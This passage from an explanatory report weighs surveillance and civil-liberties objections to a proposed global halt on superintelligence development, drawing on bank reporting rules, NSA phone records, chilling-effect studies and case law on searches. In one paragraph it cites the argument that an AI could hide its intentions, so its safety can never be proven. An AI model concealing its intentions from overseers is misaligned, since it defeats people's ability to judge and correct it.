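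This is function creep, the use of a power for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Some of it happened without anyone deciding on it. The threshold was still $10,000 half a century after the law passed, although $10,000 in 1970 was worth roughly $80,000 today. Inflation brought ordinary purchases, such as a used car, under a rule that Congress had aimed at very large sums. Similarly, a fixed training limit would reach more people as home computers got faster.

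Officials have also lowered the threshold on purpose. In March 2025 the Treasury cut it to $200 for money-service businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border, using its power to issue temporary orders. Judges blocked the order for some businesses that sued, and in September the Treasury renewed it at $1,000. The Director-General in MIRI's draft would have a similar power over the training limits, with a shorter deadline.

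The checks have also made other measures easier. During the Canadian truckers' protests in February 2022, the government used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts without court orders. It gave up those powers after nine days, and a federal court later found that it had been wrong to invoke them.

No country with a large financial sector has abandoned customer checks, though there is little evidence that they work. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seize about 0.2 percent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, but that figure doesn't measure how many crimes the checks deter. The United States has remained a democracy while requiring the checks. The case supports the critics' prediction that such a power expands and becomes permanent, but not the further claim that it ends in dictatorship.

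### Telephone records

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk after September 11, 2001, to find unknown contacts of known terrorists. The records showed which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. From 2006 a secret court approved the program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the government to obtain records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The court accepted that practically all call records were relevant, because analysts might need any of them.

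The NSA collected phone records in bulk, but analysts could search them only for numbers with a reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism, and in 2012 they searched for fewer than 300. But the NSA broke these rules. In 2009 it told the court that it had been comparing incoming records every day with a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the required standard. The program remained limited to counterterrorism, but the NSA had violated the limits on searches for years without anyone outside the government knowing.

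The public learned of the program in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave classified documents to journalists. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the secret files and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation. The program had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to a Somali militant group, but the board thought the FBI would probably have found him anyway.

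Members of Congress introduced the USA Freedom Act in October 2013 and passed it in 2015. *Framing Matters* (2018) uses this sequence to test whether changes in news coverage predict legislation. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records stopped in November 2015. Phone companies kept the records instead, and the agency could request those connected to a suspect. Even this narrower system brought in 534 million records from 40 targets in 2017. Because of technical errors, the agency deleted all the records it had collected this way in 2018 and then shut the system down. The legal authority expired in March 2020 because Congress did not renew it.

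Congress withdrew this power, so surveillance can shrink. But that took more than thirteen years and a leak that put the leaker at risk of prison. The program's failure to stop attacks also made it easier to give up. Officials running a similar check on home computers, by contrast, could always claim it was working because no one had built a superintelligence.

### Covid restrictions

Zvi Mowshowitz cites the pandemic to defend Plan A against the charge of authoritarianism. Governments closed businesses, kept people indoors and required vaccination. He argues that people accepted these drastic violations of liberty because the alternative looked worse, even though the disease killed only a small percentage of those it infected. He would undo many such intrusions, but does not think they made the United States or Britain authoritarian.

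Most Covid restrictions ended. England lifted its last major domestic restrictions in February 2022, and the US government ended its public health emergency in May 2023. China kept its much harsher system until December 2022 and dropped it within weeks of large protests.

Governments have a worse record of keeping data to its original purpose. Singapore's government promised that its contact-tracing app would be used only to trace contacts. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could demand the data and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to serious crimes, and the government shut the system down in 2023. In Germany, police in Mainz used data from a restaurant check-in app to find witnesses to a death, which the law did not allow. Officials in the Chinese province of Henan went furthest in 2022 by giving 1,317 people the red health code that meant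 infection risk, to stop them from traveling to protest about frozen bank deposits.

In March 2020 the American government also began using health powers to expel migrants at the border without the usual hearings, on the ground that they might spread disease. It carried out well over two million expulsions, and the policy lasted until May 2023, long after most Americans had gone back to normal life. The health agency had tried to end it a year earlier, but a judge ordered it to continue.

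The contact-tracing system that Apple and Google built had no comparable scandal, because each phone compared its own encounters and no central list existed for the police to request. A chip that blocks the training of large models would have the same advantage over a register or a scanner, because it would collect no information for officials to misuse. Officials could still change what the chip blocks if its rules could be updated.

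### How far the cases carry over

Section 215 had an expiry date, so in 2015 Congress had to vote to keep it. Covid restrictions had no single end date, but anyone could follow the published figures and see when hospitals were no longer full. The bank rules have neither an expiry date nor a visible point at which they are no longer needed. A halt would be closest to the bank rules, because MIRI's draft sets no end date and only specialists could judge whether alignment research had succeeded well enough to lift the restrictions.

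The cases are poor guides to a halt for another reason. Bank regulators and drug police miss most of what they look for, yet governments still think the rules worthwhile. If a single undetected training run could be fatal, a government would face much more pressure to widen its checks after every near miss. A power over home computers may therefore spread further than these earlier powers did. But the problem may also be smaller than in the earlier cases, since a US-China agreement would be public from the start and would give each government a reason to watch for the other's abuse of inspections.

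None of these cases shows whether monitoring would be worth the harm to civil liberties. The telephone program looks bad partly because it prevented so little. If monitoring did prevent the extinction that MIRI predicts, many people would accept function creep on the scale of the bank rules. The cases do bear on the forecast that such powers spread, since all three spread to some extent, whether in purpose, in reach or through rule-breaking.

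### How people behave when they feel watched

Surveillance can also do harm even when officials follow every rule. One such harm is what lawyers call a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful acts because they fear the consequences. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects of Trump’s War on Free Speech* (2026) reports an argument by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier that this kind of fear explains why many young Americans are not protesting. The effect is hard to measure because researchers have to count things people did not do. The Snowden disclosures gave them a chance to measure it, because millions of people learned on a known date that the government might be watching them online.

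Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose them from a list of terrorism-related words that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb." Together they drew 81 million views. He then fitted this equation:

views = a + b × month + c × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + d × months since the disclosures

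Here c measures a sudden change and d a change in the trend. The result depends on whether he included the page on Hamas, the Palestinian militant group, whose views rose sharply during two wars in Gaza. With that page included, total views immediately fell by more than 30 percent, but the trend afterwards did not change significantly. Without it, they fell by 24 percent, and a rise of about 41,000 views a month turned into a decline of about 26,000.

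Wikipedia as a whole also lost 15 percent of its views in June 2013, so Penney compared several groups of articles. The table shows how much each group's views fell that month. Two groups have a range because the figure changes when corrected for the effect of one month's views on the next.

| Group of articles | Fall in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 terrorism topics that people rated most sensitive | 25 to 26 percent |
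| Domestic security agencies | 7 to 19 percent, not statistically significant |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2 percent, not statistically significant |
| All English Wikipedia | 15 percent |

Penney attributes the gap of about 10 points between the sensitive topics and the whole site to the chilling effect. That is plausible, but the infrastructure articles differed from the site's average by 13 points in the other direction, which surveillance would not explain. Groups this small evidently vary a good deal by themselves. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was watching. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the unlikely side.

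The evidence for the lasting decline is weaker than the evidence for the sudden drop. An informal reanalysis that extended the data to 2019 found that the trend had recovered, and found no comparable effect in five other languages. The reanalysis has its own problems, including a change of data source and many missing days. A review of research on Wikipedia, *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), still presents the chilling effect as fact.

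Alex Marthews, who runs a civil-liberties group, and the economist Catherine Tucker studied how Google searches changed after the disclosures about NSA surveillance. They had people rate 282 search terms by how much trouble each might cause with the government or with a friend. Tucker described the method in a note that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. In the United States, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by around 5 percent. In ten of its trading partners, people also searched less for private matters such as "eating disorder."

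StatsChat (2014), a statistics blog, called the change small but definite, but said searches in the other categories fell by a similar amount. If so, fear of the government may not be the whole explanation. A later version of the study covered 41 countries and again found a significant fall. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* quotes Tucker, who was skeptical at first, as saying that the chill "is definitely happening."

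*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* reports weaker evidence of change, based on records of American internet use between May 2013 and January 2014. Searches for "privacy" barely rose. Visits to web pages about privacy rose 4 percent in the first week, then fell as much as 13 percent below their earlier level. Tor, a tool that hides who is visiting which site, gained at most 15,000 American users before an unrelated surge. The birth of a British prince that July attracted far more searches. These figures don't directly contradict Penney, because they measure interest in privacy rather than avoidance of sensitive topics, and somebody may stop reading about explosives without installing privacy tools. But the figures make it harder to believe that the disclosures deeply changed how most people used the internet. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2015), 22 percent of American adults said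 they had changed their habits at least somewhat.

Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from everything else that happened in June 2013. An early experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff had only 255 participants. According to Motherboard, she showed some of them messages about government surveillance and then asked all of them about an invented Facebook post on American airstrikes. Participants who thought surveillance was justified became less willing to give an opinion they believed was unpopular. Stoycheff told Quartz that much more work was needed before drawing conclusions.

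Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), tested 827 Swiss internet users over six weeks. Every three days, each person received a notification and a news article, which were randomly assigned to mention the tracking of personal data or not. After the versions about tracking, people's comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and the odds that they felt comfortable searching for a sensitive topic fell by 13 percent. However, people who received more of these articles over the six weeks were not consistently less comfortable than people who received fewer. The articles also differed in more than the mention of tracking, so some of the discomfort may have come from the stories themselves. On abortion, for example, one group read about a new ban and the other about women who deleted period-tracking apps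 for fear of prosecution.

Other experiments that Festic and colleagues list had mixed results. For example, teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection had no significant effect on their behavior. Together, the studies suggest that awareness of surveillance makes some people in democracies a little more cautious for a while. The evidence that it silences large numbers of them for years is weak.

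Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, studied Kazakhstan, where people have more to fear. In 2019 the government made people install a certificate on their devices that let the authorities decrypt their internet traffic. The measure was in force for about three weeks and targeted mainly social media and messaging. Four years later Karpa surveyed 5,025 people. Those who read a reminder that the government could see their online activity were 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse to answer politically sensitive questions. Among people who followed foreign media, the increase was 6.1 points. The reminder had no such effect on a harmless question about working hours, according to *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, a summary of the experiment.

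Karpa also told some participants that encryption protected their answers, but they spoke no more freely than the others. Any scheme that depends on public trust could have the same problem. People may hold back even if a scanner does ignore private files, or an AI service does not store conversations, as promised.

Automating the checks may not help either. In the four experiments in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, participants monitored by software felt less in control than those monitored by a person, and resisted more. But most of this research concerns people who fear that somebody will learn what they read or think. A program that inspected files would reveal this, while a chip that only counted operations would not, so the studies are a much stronger objection to enforcing a limit on home computers with the program than with the chip.

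### Public support for a halt

Polls show considerable support for stopping or delaying superintelligence. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, published in October 2025, 64 percent said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Five percent wanted it as fast as possible. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60 percent of British respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Both sponsors want such limits, and they chose the questions. A Gallup survey in spring 2025 found that 80 percent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

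None of these questions mentioned monitoring private computers or any other way of enforcing a halt, so the answers are not evidence that people consent to these measures. Most people have also had little reason to think about how a ban like this would work. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people would accept particular measures, such as a register of graphics cards or home computers that cannot train AI, and by asking again after respondents had heard the case against those measures.

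## What constitutions and human-rights law would allow

Constitutions and human-rights treaties limit how far officials may go into a person's home or computer. Judges have applied those limits to heat sensors, phones and mass interception of messages, and their rulings are the best guide to what a government could lawfully do to enforce a halt on home computers. The polls on a halt did not ask about monitoring, but the rulings are some evidence of what is legitimate, since the limits they apply predate the argument about AI.

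### Homes and the warrant rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. A court asks first whether officials carried out a search, and then whether it was reasonable. To search for evidence of a crime, police generally need a warrant. A judge must find probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence, and the warrant must describe precisely what the police may search. A check on every home computer would fail this test, because nearly all of the owners would have given officials no reason to suspect them.

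The closest case to a hidden training run is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that scanning a home with a heat sensor was a search. In 1992 federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana under strong lamps at his home in Oregon. They scanned the house from a parked car and saw that the garage roof was unusually warm. The government argued that the sensor recorded only heat from the outside of the building and had shown nothing intimate. The Court replied that in a home "all details are intimate details," and contrasted houses with industrial sites, which the government may photograph from the air. A graphics card that trains a model for months also gives off heat, so officials could use heat to look for a data center without a warrant, but probably not for a hobbyist training a model at home. However, the ruling covers only devices that the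 public does not generally use, so it may offer less protection now that shops sell heat cameras that plug into a phone.

In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when its meters recorded each home's power use every 15 minutes, because the readings showed what happened inside. The court found the search reasonable because the city collected the data to run its grid, not to find criminals. But it warned that easier police access could change that conclusion, and a government that used the meters to enforce a limit on AI training would give its enforcers that access.

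The law also protects the computer itself. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before searching the phone of someone they have arrested, even though they may search that person's pockets without one. The justices described phones as "minicomputers" that hold far more than anyone could carry on paper.

Records that a company holds have traditionally had less protection. For decades the police could get bank records and lists of dialed numbers without a warrant, on the theory that customers had already shared them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend that theory to the location records that phone companies keep. *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, went further. Police in Virginia had required Google to provide data on every phone within 150 meters of a robbed credit union, at first without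 names. They then asked for more detail on a smaller group and finally for the identities of three users. Six justices agreed that this was a search, even though it covered only a couple of hours. The majority compared the location records to emails and documents, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

A government might check home computers in a similar way, with anonymous alerts first, then a closer look, then names. The justices left the appeals court to decide whether a single warrant can authorize such a sequence. Two of them thought the later steps had already failed, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Even if the appeals court upholds the warrant, its ruling might not extend to sweeping a million computers for illegal training, because the police in that case knew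 that someone had committed a robbery at that spot, while officials running the sweep would not know that there had been a crime.

American courts would probably accept a register of graphics-card buyers, because it resembles bank records more than a log of a person's movements. It could still be unpopular. Gun dealers have to record their sales, but Congress has forbidden the federal government to turn those records into a national register of owners.

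The hardest case for privacy advocates is a chip that reports only whether its owner has broken the training limit. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that a police dog's sniff at a stopped car was not a search, because it could reveal only illegal drugs, which nobody has a right to possess. Defenders of a halt could make the same argument for the chip, but the chip would sometimes report lawful work by mistake. The court has also ruled that police conduct a search when they take a drug dog onto a family's porch or attach a tracking device to a suspect's car. Requiring a chip inside a home computer looks closer to those two cases than to the traffic stop.

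### Inspecting businesses

Officials may inspect some businesses without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a Brooklyn junkyard, the Supreme Court set three conditions for such inspections in a "closely regulated" industry. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, it must need surprise inspections to do so, and the law must tell owners what to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion. In 2015 the Court counted only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels.

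Data centers have no long history of close regulation. But in a 1981 case about mines, the Supreme Court said that such a history is not required, because otherwise officials could never inspect a dangerous new industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. Congress could regulate AI data centers on the same reasoning. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American meat producers cannot slaughter animals without a government inspector on site. If judges refused to allow warrantless inspections of data centers, inspectors could still get an administrative warrant, which requires a reasonable inspection plan instead of evidence against the owner. After the ruling on Google's location records, an inspector's right to enter the building would probably not include a right to read customers'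 private files or conversations.

This exception would not extend to homes. An inspector may enter a gun dealer's storeroom during business hours, but not a gun owner's house. The law could require a hobbyist to get a license for a large training run and accept inspections in return, as some gun dealers who work from home do. It could not easily impose the same conditions on everyone who owns a gaming graphics card.

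A government could try to search computers without evidence against each owner by asking for a warrant that covers everyone with a powerful graphics card. There is a precedent in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), in which a San Francisco tenant had refused to let in a housing inspector. The Supreme Court held that inspectors need a warrant, but that a judge may issue one for a whole neighborhood based on such things as the age of its buildings. The justices gave three reasons: the public had long accepted housing inspections, nothing else would find the dangers, and the visits were neither personal nor aimed at finding crimes. Enforcers of a halt might well be able to show that nothing else would work. They would struggle with the other two reasons, especially the third, because searching somebody's computer is very personal and the purpose would be to find an illegal act.

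A treaty would not remove these limits. In 1957 a plurality of four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution, and American courts have accepted that principle since.

### The chemical-weapons precedent

The United States has already agreed to let foreign inspectors into private American businesses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997, provides for routine inspections of plants that handle certain chemicals and for challenge inspections, which one country can demand of another that it suspects of violating the convention. MIRI modeled the challenge inspections in its draft treaty on the convention's.

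Congress passed a law in 1998 to carry out the convention. Under the U.S. Code, the government must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason." If the owner refuses, the government can go to a judge, who normally hears only its side. The table compares these rules with MIRI's draft.

| | American chemical-weapons law | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
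| If the owner refuses a routine inspection | Administrative warrant, with no evidence of wrongdoing | Monitored facilities must accept continuous inspection |
| If the owner refuses a challenge inspection | Criminal warrant, based on probable cause | The country must give access within 24 hours |
| Evidence for a challenge | Enough to persuade an American judge | "Credible information" that satisfies the council |
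| Yearly limit | 20 routine inspections nationwide for the least dangerous plants | 20 challenge inspections in each country |
| Who can block an inspection | The President, on national-security grounds | Either the United States or China |

American law also bars inspectors from seeing research data, prices and personnel files unless the Chemical Weapons Convention requires it, and from sending chemical samples to laboratories abroad. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections* applies to any "plant, plant site, or other facility or location," which is broad enough to include a house. A foreign government that suspected an American of making nerve gas in a garage could ask for an inspection, but a judge would have to find probable cause before anyone entered against the owner's will.

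This is the best evidence that a strict arms treaty can coexist with the warrant rule, and it suggests how Congress might write a law for a halt. The convention allows for that rule by letting a country take account of its own constitutional limits on searches when it grants access. MIRI's clause on challenge inspections has no such exception, so the United States would violate MIRI's treaty if a judge refused a warrant on constitutional grounds and the government complied.

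The Chemical Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than it looks. No country requested a challenge inspection in its first quarter-century, so nobody knows how a judge would handle one. Its inspectors also usually visit factories that have declared themselves, rather than searching for one offender among millions of people who own the same ordinary equipment.

American prosecutors once used the chemical-weapons law against a private person. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend. Between November 2006 and June 2007 she went to the friend's house at least 24 times and spread irritating chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered one minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with using a chemical weapon. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the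 chemical-weapons conviction in *Bond v. United States*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution leaves local crime mainly to the states, and that judges should not read a federal law to cover it unless Congress has clearly said so. He added that an ordinary speaker of English would not call what Bond did a chemical attack.

Civil libertarians can cite the case as a warning, since officials used a power meant for war and terrorism in a quarrel between neighbors. Advocates of a halt can reply that the courts stopped the officials, though it took seven years. The ruling would also affect how judges read a law based on MIRI's draft. A judge who followed the chief justice's approach might refuse to presume that a student with four gaming cards was trying to build superintelligence.

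But Congress could avoid the problem by stating plainly that the limits apply to private individuals at home. Three justices would have gone further and denied that a treaty gives Congress any power over such crimes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, an analysis of the case. The analysis adds that the justices did not consider whether Congress could rely on its power over interstate commerce instead. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that this power lets Congress ban growing marijuana at home for personal medical use. A ban on training certain models at home would probably be constitutional too, and the main legal obstacle would be finding out who had broken it.

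### Compensation for chips

Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could move chips into monitored facilities through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment would then require fair compensation. At the 2025 price in the draft, the government would owe a university lab with 20 H100s about $625,000. They also propose voluntary programs in which governments would buy chips, or owners would keep their chips in a monitored building and perhaps get cheap electricity. Governments would also buy broken chips, at a lower price, so that nobody could repair them in secret.

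If the government takes the chips, it must pay for them, as it had to pay California farmers for raisins that it took off the market. If it only forbids a use, it often owes nothing. In 1887 the Supreme Court refused to compensate a Kansas brewer whose brewery had lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. In 1979 it let Congress ban the sale of eagle feathers that people already owned. So a ban on training with gaming cards might cost the government nothing, but if 100 million people each had a card worth $500, collecting the cards could cost $50 billion.

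A monitoring device that the government made people add to computers they already owned would fall between these cases. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her accept a cable-television box on her building, however little space it took up. New York had set the landlord's compensation at one dollar. Takings law would give a computer's owner a claim to compensation, probably not much, but no right to refuse the device.

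### The European test

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries. Its Article 8 protects private life, the home and correspondence, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints. A government that interferes with these rights has to pass a test in several steps:

1. Lawfulness: a published law must let people foresee how officials will use the power, and must protect them against abuse.
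2. Necessity: the measure must serve an accepted aim, such as national security, and meet a pressing need that milder means would not meet.
3. Proportionality: the benefit must justify the intrusion.

Preventing human extinction is clearly an accepted aim, and judges give governments considerable latitude over national security. The later steps of the legal analysis are more difficult, and their results differ from one measure to another.

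Human-rights law would probably allow a register of graphics-card purchases. Germany requires mobile-phone companies to record the name, address and birth date of everyone who buys a SIM card, even a prepaid one. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights accepted this by six votes to one, because the records were limited and did not show whom anyone had called. A register of graphics cards could meet the lawfulness requirement if the statute listed what sellers must record and who may search the register. It would be proportionate because, like the SIM register, it would not show how buyers used their cards. Necessity would be harder to show. The police already use phone records to solve crimes, whereas a register of gaming cards would serve little purpose until one card, or a few together, could train a dangerous AI model.

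A chip that cannot train large models raises little privacy concern under Article 8 because it collects no data. An owner would have to bring a property complaint instead, and the convention lets governments control the use of property in the general interest. Someone who buys a new card with the restriction built in has not lost anything they owned. The restriction's lawfulness would be in doubt if officials could change it after the sale, since buyers could not foresee what their machines would be allowed to do. It would also be harder to justify as necessary if owners could easily remove it, as they did with NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining.

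Continuous reporting of what a machine runs would be the most difficult measure to defend in court. A careful statute could satisfy the first step by specifying which programs the computer reports, who sees the reports and when officials delete them. At the second step, judges would ask why requiring chips that cannot train AI models would not be enough. The government could answer that hundreds of millions of older machines lack such a chip, and that argument would hold for a few years. The third step is the hardest, because the state would be watching the whole population to find a handful of people.

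The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled out surveillance on that scale. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), its Grand Chamber held that countries may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security. But it required safeguards at every stage, including independent approval at the start, supervision during the interception and a review afterwards. The British system failed because a government minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants, and because the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use. Defenders of a halt could design a reporting system to meet these conditions.

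Russia ordered the messaging service Telegram to help its security service decrypt some users' messages, which Telegram said it could do only by weakening encryption for everybody. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that this was disproportionate. Software that reports from every computer would likewise expose all owners in order to catch a few. Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar position in 2008, when it recognized a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's computer. Officials there may secretly access a computer only with a judge's approval and concrete signs of danger to something as important as human life or the existence of the state. Superintelligence could be such a danger, but officials would need concrete signs of it in the particular case.

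Constitutions and human-rights law might allow an independently supervised system that reported only whether a computer was within the training limit, but they would almost certainly not allow a log of every program a person ran.

Timing makes the monitoring for a halt harder to justify legally. European judges ask for evidence of a real threat. The EU's high court, for example, lets governments order the general retention of phone and internet records only for a limited period, and only when a serious threat to national security is present or foreseeable. But MIRI wants limits that take effect before anyone can demonstrate the danger. Before the endpoint, a government could not easily prove that it needed to monitor home computers. Once it had the proof, it might have only months to set up a system that met the court's conditions.

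### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators have tried to protect computing directly. On April 16, 2025, Montana's governor signed the first such law, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). It gives Montanans a fundamental right "to own and make use of technological tools, including computational resources," as quoted in Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*. The state may restrict lawful private computing only with narrow measures that serve a compelling interest. In the preamble to the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the Montana Legislature objects to far-reaching state and federal proposals to limit private use of computers.

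The law grew out of an earlier Montana statute on cryptocurrency mining. A free-market think tank, the Frontier Institute, promoted it, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, sits on the institute's board. Zolnikov wanted to show that Montana was going the opposite way from states that regulate AI. *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute* (Zhukova, 2025) criticizes the act for its vague rules and lack of penalties.

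Few states have followed Montana. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, Arizona passed a narrower law in 2025 that only stops local governments from restricting the computing people do at home. Arizona's law is closer to the civil-liberties objection than Montana's, though its supporters were thinking mainly of people who mine cryptocurrency. In New Hampshire, the House passed a right-to-compute bill in March 2026 after a committee backed it 15 to 0. According to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), the Senate sent the bill to "interim study" in May. In practice, that meant it would not pass that year.

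None of these laws could stop a national halt. Federal laws and treaties override state law, and Montana's act protects only lawful computing, so it would not cover training that federal law banned. States could still make a halt harder to enforce, because the Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress cannot make local police carry out a federal program, in that case background checks on gun buyers. A federal agency that wanted to check homes in Montana might have to do so without the sheriffs' help. The state laws are weak evidence of what people think is legitimate, because they owe more to the business interests of miners and data centers than to fear of searches.

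### Emergencies and countries without such courts

All these rules depend on judges upholding them under pressure, and the record is mixed. In 1944 the Supreme Court let the army exclude Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and it did not disown that decision until 2018. In May 2020 it declined to suspend California's limits on church attendance during the pandemic, but six months later it blocked stricter limits in New York. When the Court struck down police checkpoints for drugs in Indianapolis in 2000, it left room for emergencies, adding that a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. Officials who thought somebody was days away from training a superintelligence would surely rely on that remark, but it would do much less to justify monitoring in the fifteenth year of a halt.

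The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments suspend some rights, including privacy, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Ten countries notified the Council of Europe that they were doing so during the pandemic. Such an emergency can last for years. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 1978, and again in 1993, that Britain faced one in Northern Ireland.

Courts may also never rule on whether the monitoring is legal. In 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance program because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Owners who did not know what their computers reported would face the same difficulty.

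A global halt would include many countries where no court can overrule the government. China's constitution protects the privacy of correspondence, but Chinese judges cannot strike down a law that violates it. China signed the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022. If a halt depended on monitoring home computers, people's legal protection would therefore vary greatly between countries, even if every government applied the same treaty.

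Americans would also have less protection against surveillance by foreign governments. Under MIRI's draft, each country promises not to interfere when other countries' intelligence services check its compliance in ways that international law allows. The technical body would pass everything it received to both Washington and Beijing. The Fourth Amendment does not restrain Chinese intelligence officers, and American courts generally admit evidence that foreign agents gathered on their own. An American whose computer a Chinese agency had read might have nobody to sue. The European Court of Human Rights has at least required safeguards when a government receives intercepted material from abroad.

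## Whether a halt would bring tyranny or prevent it

The most serious objection to a halt is that it would help a government that no longer cares about the law take power and keep it. Courts can do much less to restrain such a government than one that wants to stay lawful. Critics fear lock-in, in which a political order, such as a dictatorship, becomes practically impossible to reverse. MIRI fears lock-in too, but expects it to come from the race to superintelligence. Nobody can settle this from experience, since no government has enforced a halt and nobody has built a superintelligence.

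### Pauses that outlast their purpose

In a 2023 online debate that followed the open letter asking for a six-month pause, critics developed the charge that a halt would bring tyranny. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a worldwide pause was probably unattainable, and that if governments did manage one, the institutions needed to enforce it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

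Most of Belrose's essay is about alignment, and argues that a pause would slow it by keeping researchers from testing their ideas on stronger models. The last part considers a pause that only some countries join and that doesn't restrict chip development. Computing power per dollar had doubled about every 2.5 years, a rate that would let developers buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Lifting the pause would then cause a sudden jump in AI abilities, and until then enforcement would get harder every year as hardware became cheaper and smaller. MIRI's draft addresses part of this, since it binds both the United States and China and restricts research on better chips. It doesn't address the point about tyranny, for which Belrose referred readers to Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate (not MIRI's Peter Barnett).

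Matthew Barnett argues that a government that demanded proof of safety would keep extending an AI pause, because nobody can prove that an AI is safe if the worry is that it hides its intentions. He cited Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became a plan to close every plant. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that laws with no set expiry date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

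A long pause would be hard to maintain because any country that broke it might become richer than the rest of the world combined. Governments can't stop each other from becoming tax havens, which pays far less. Training would also keep getting cheaper. In 2023, Barnett put the cost of training with 10²⁴ FLOP, now the ban threshold in MIRI's draft, at about $1 million. Much progress in algorithms comes from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping it would mean policing what people ordinarily regard as free speech. Barnett concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he called this uncertain.

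He agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, and would have accepted the police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. But in 2023 he thought the evidence for that was far too abstract.

Some pauses have ended, including the moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 funding pause on dangerous pathogen research, both of which Barnett himself listed. Even if a halt could not last without a police state, governments might not build one. Most democracies might let the halt lapse instead, so it would fail without bringing tyranny. Barnett allowed for this reading. But a government that had come to believe MIRI's forecast of extinction would be the least willing to let the halt lapse.

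### Concentrating power against an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that if they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse, because such measures concentrate power. They worry more about terrorists, hackers and companies that widen inequality, and they think the remedy for those dangers is to spread power and access more widely. They also raise the surveillance objection, arguing that watching data centers becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so restrictions would need ever harsher enforcement to keep working.

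Their alternative is resilience. In a later essay by the same pair, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call nonproliferation (keeping a dangerous technology in few hands) brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Resilience would put defenses in many places, for example through faster software repairs and better preparation for epidemics. They warn that governments that neglect resilience will end up forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective.

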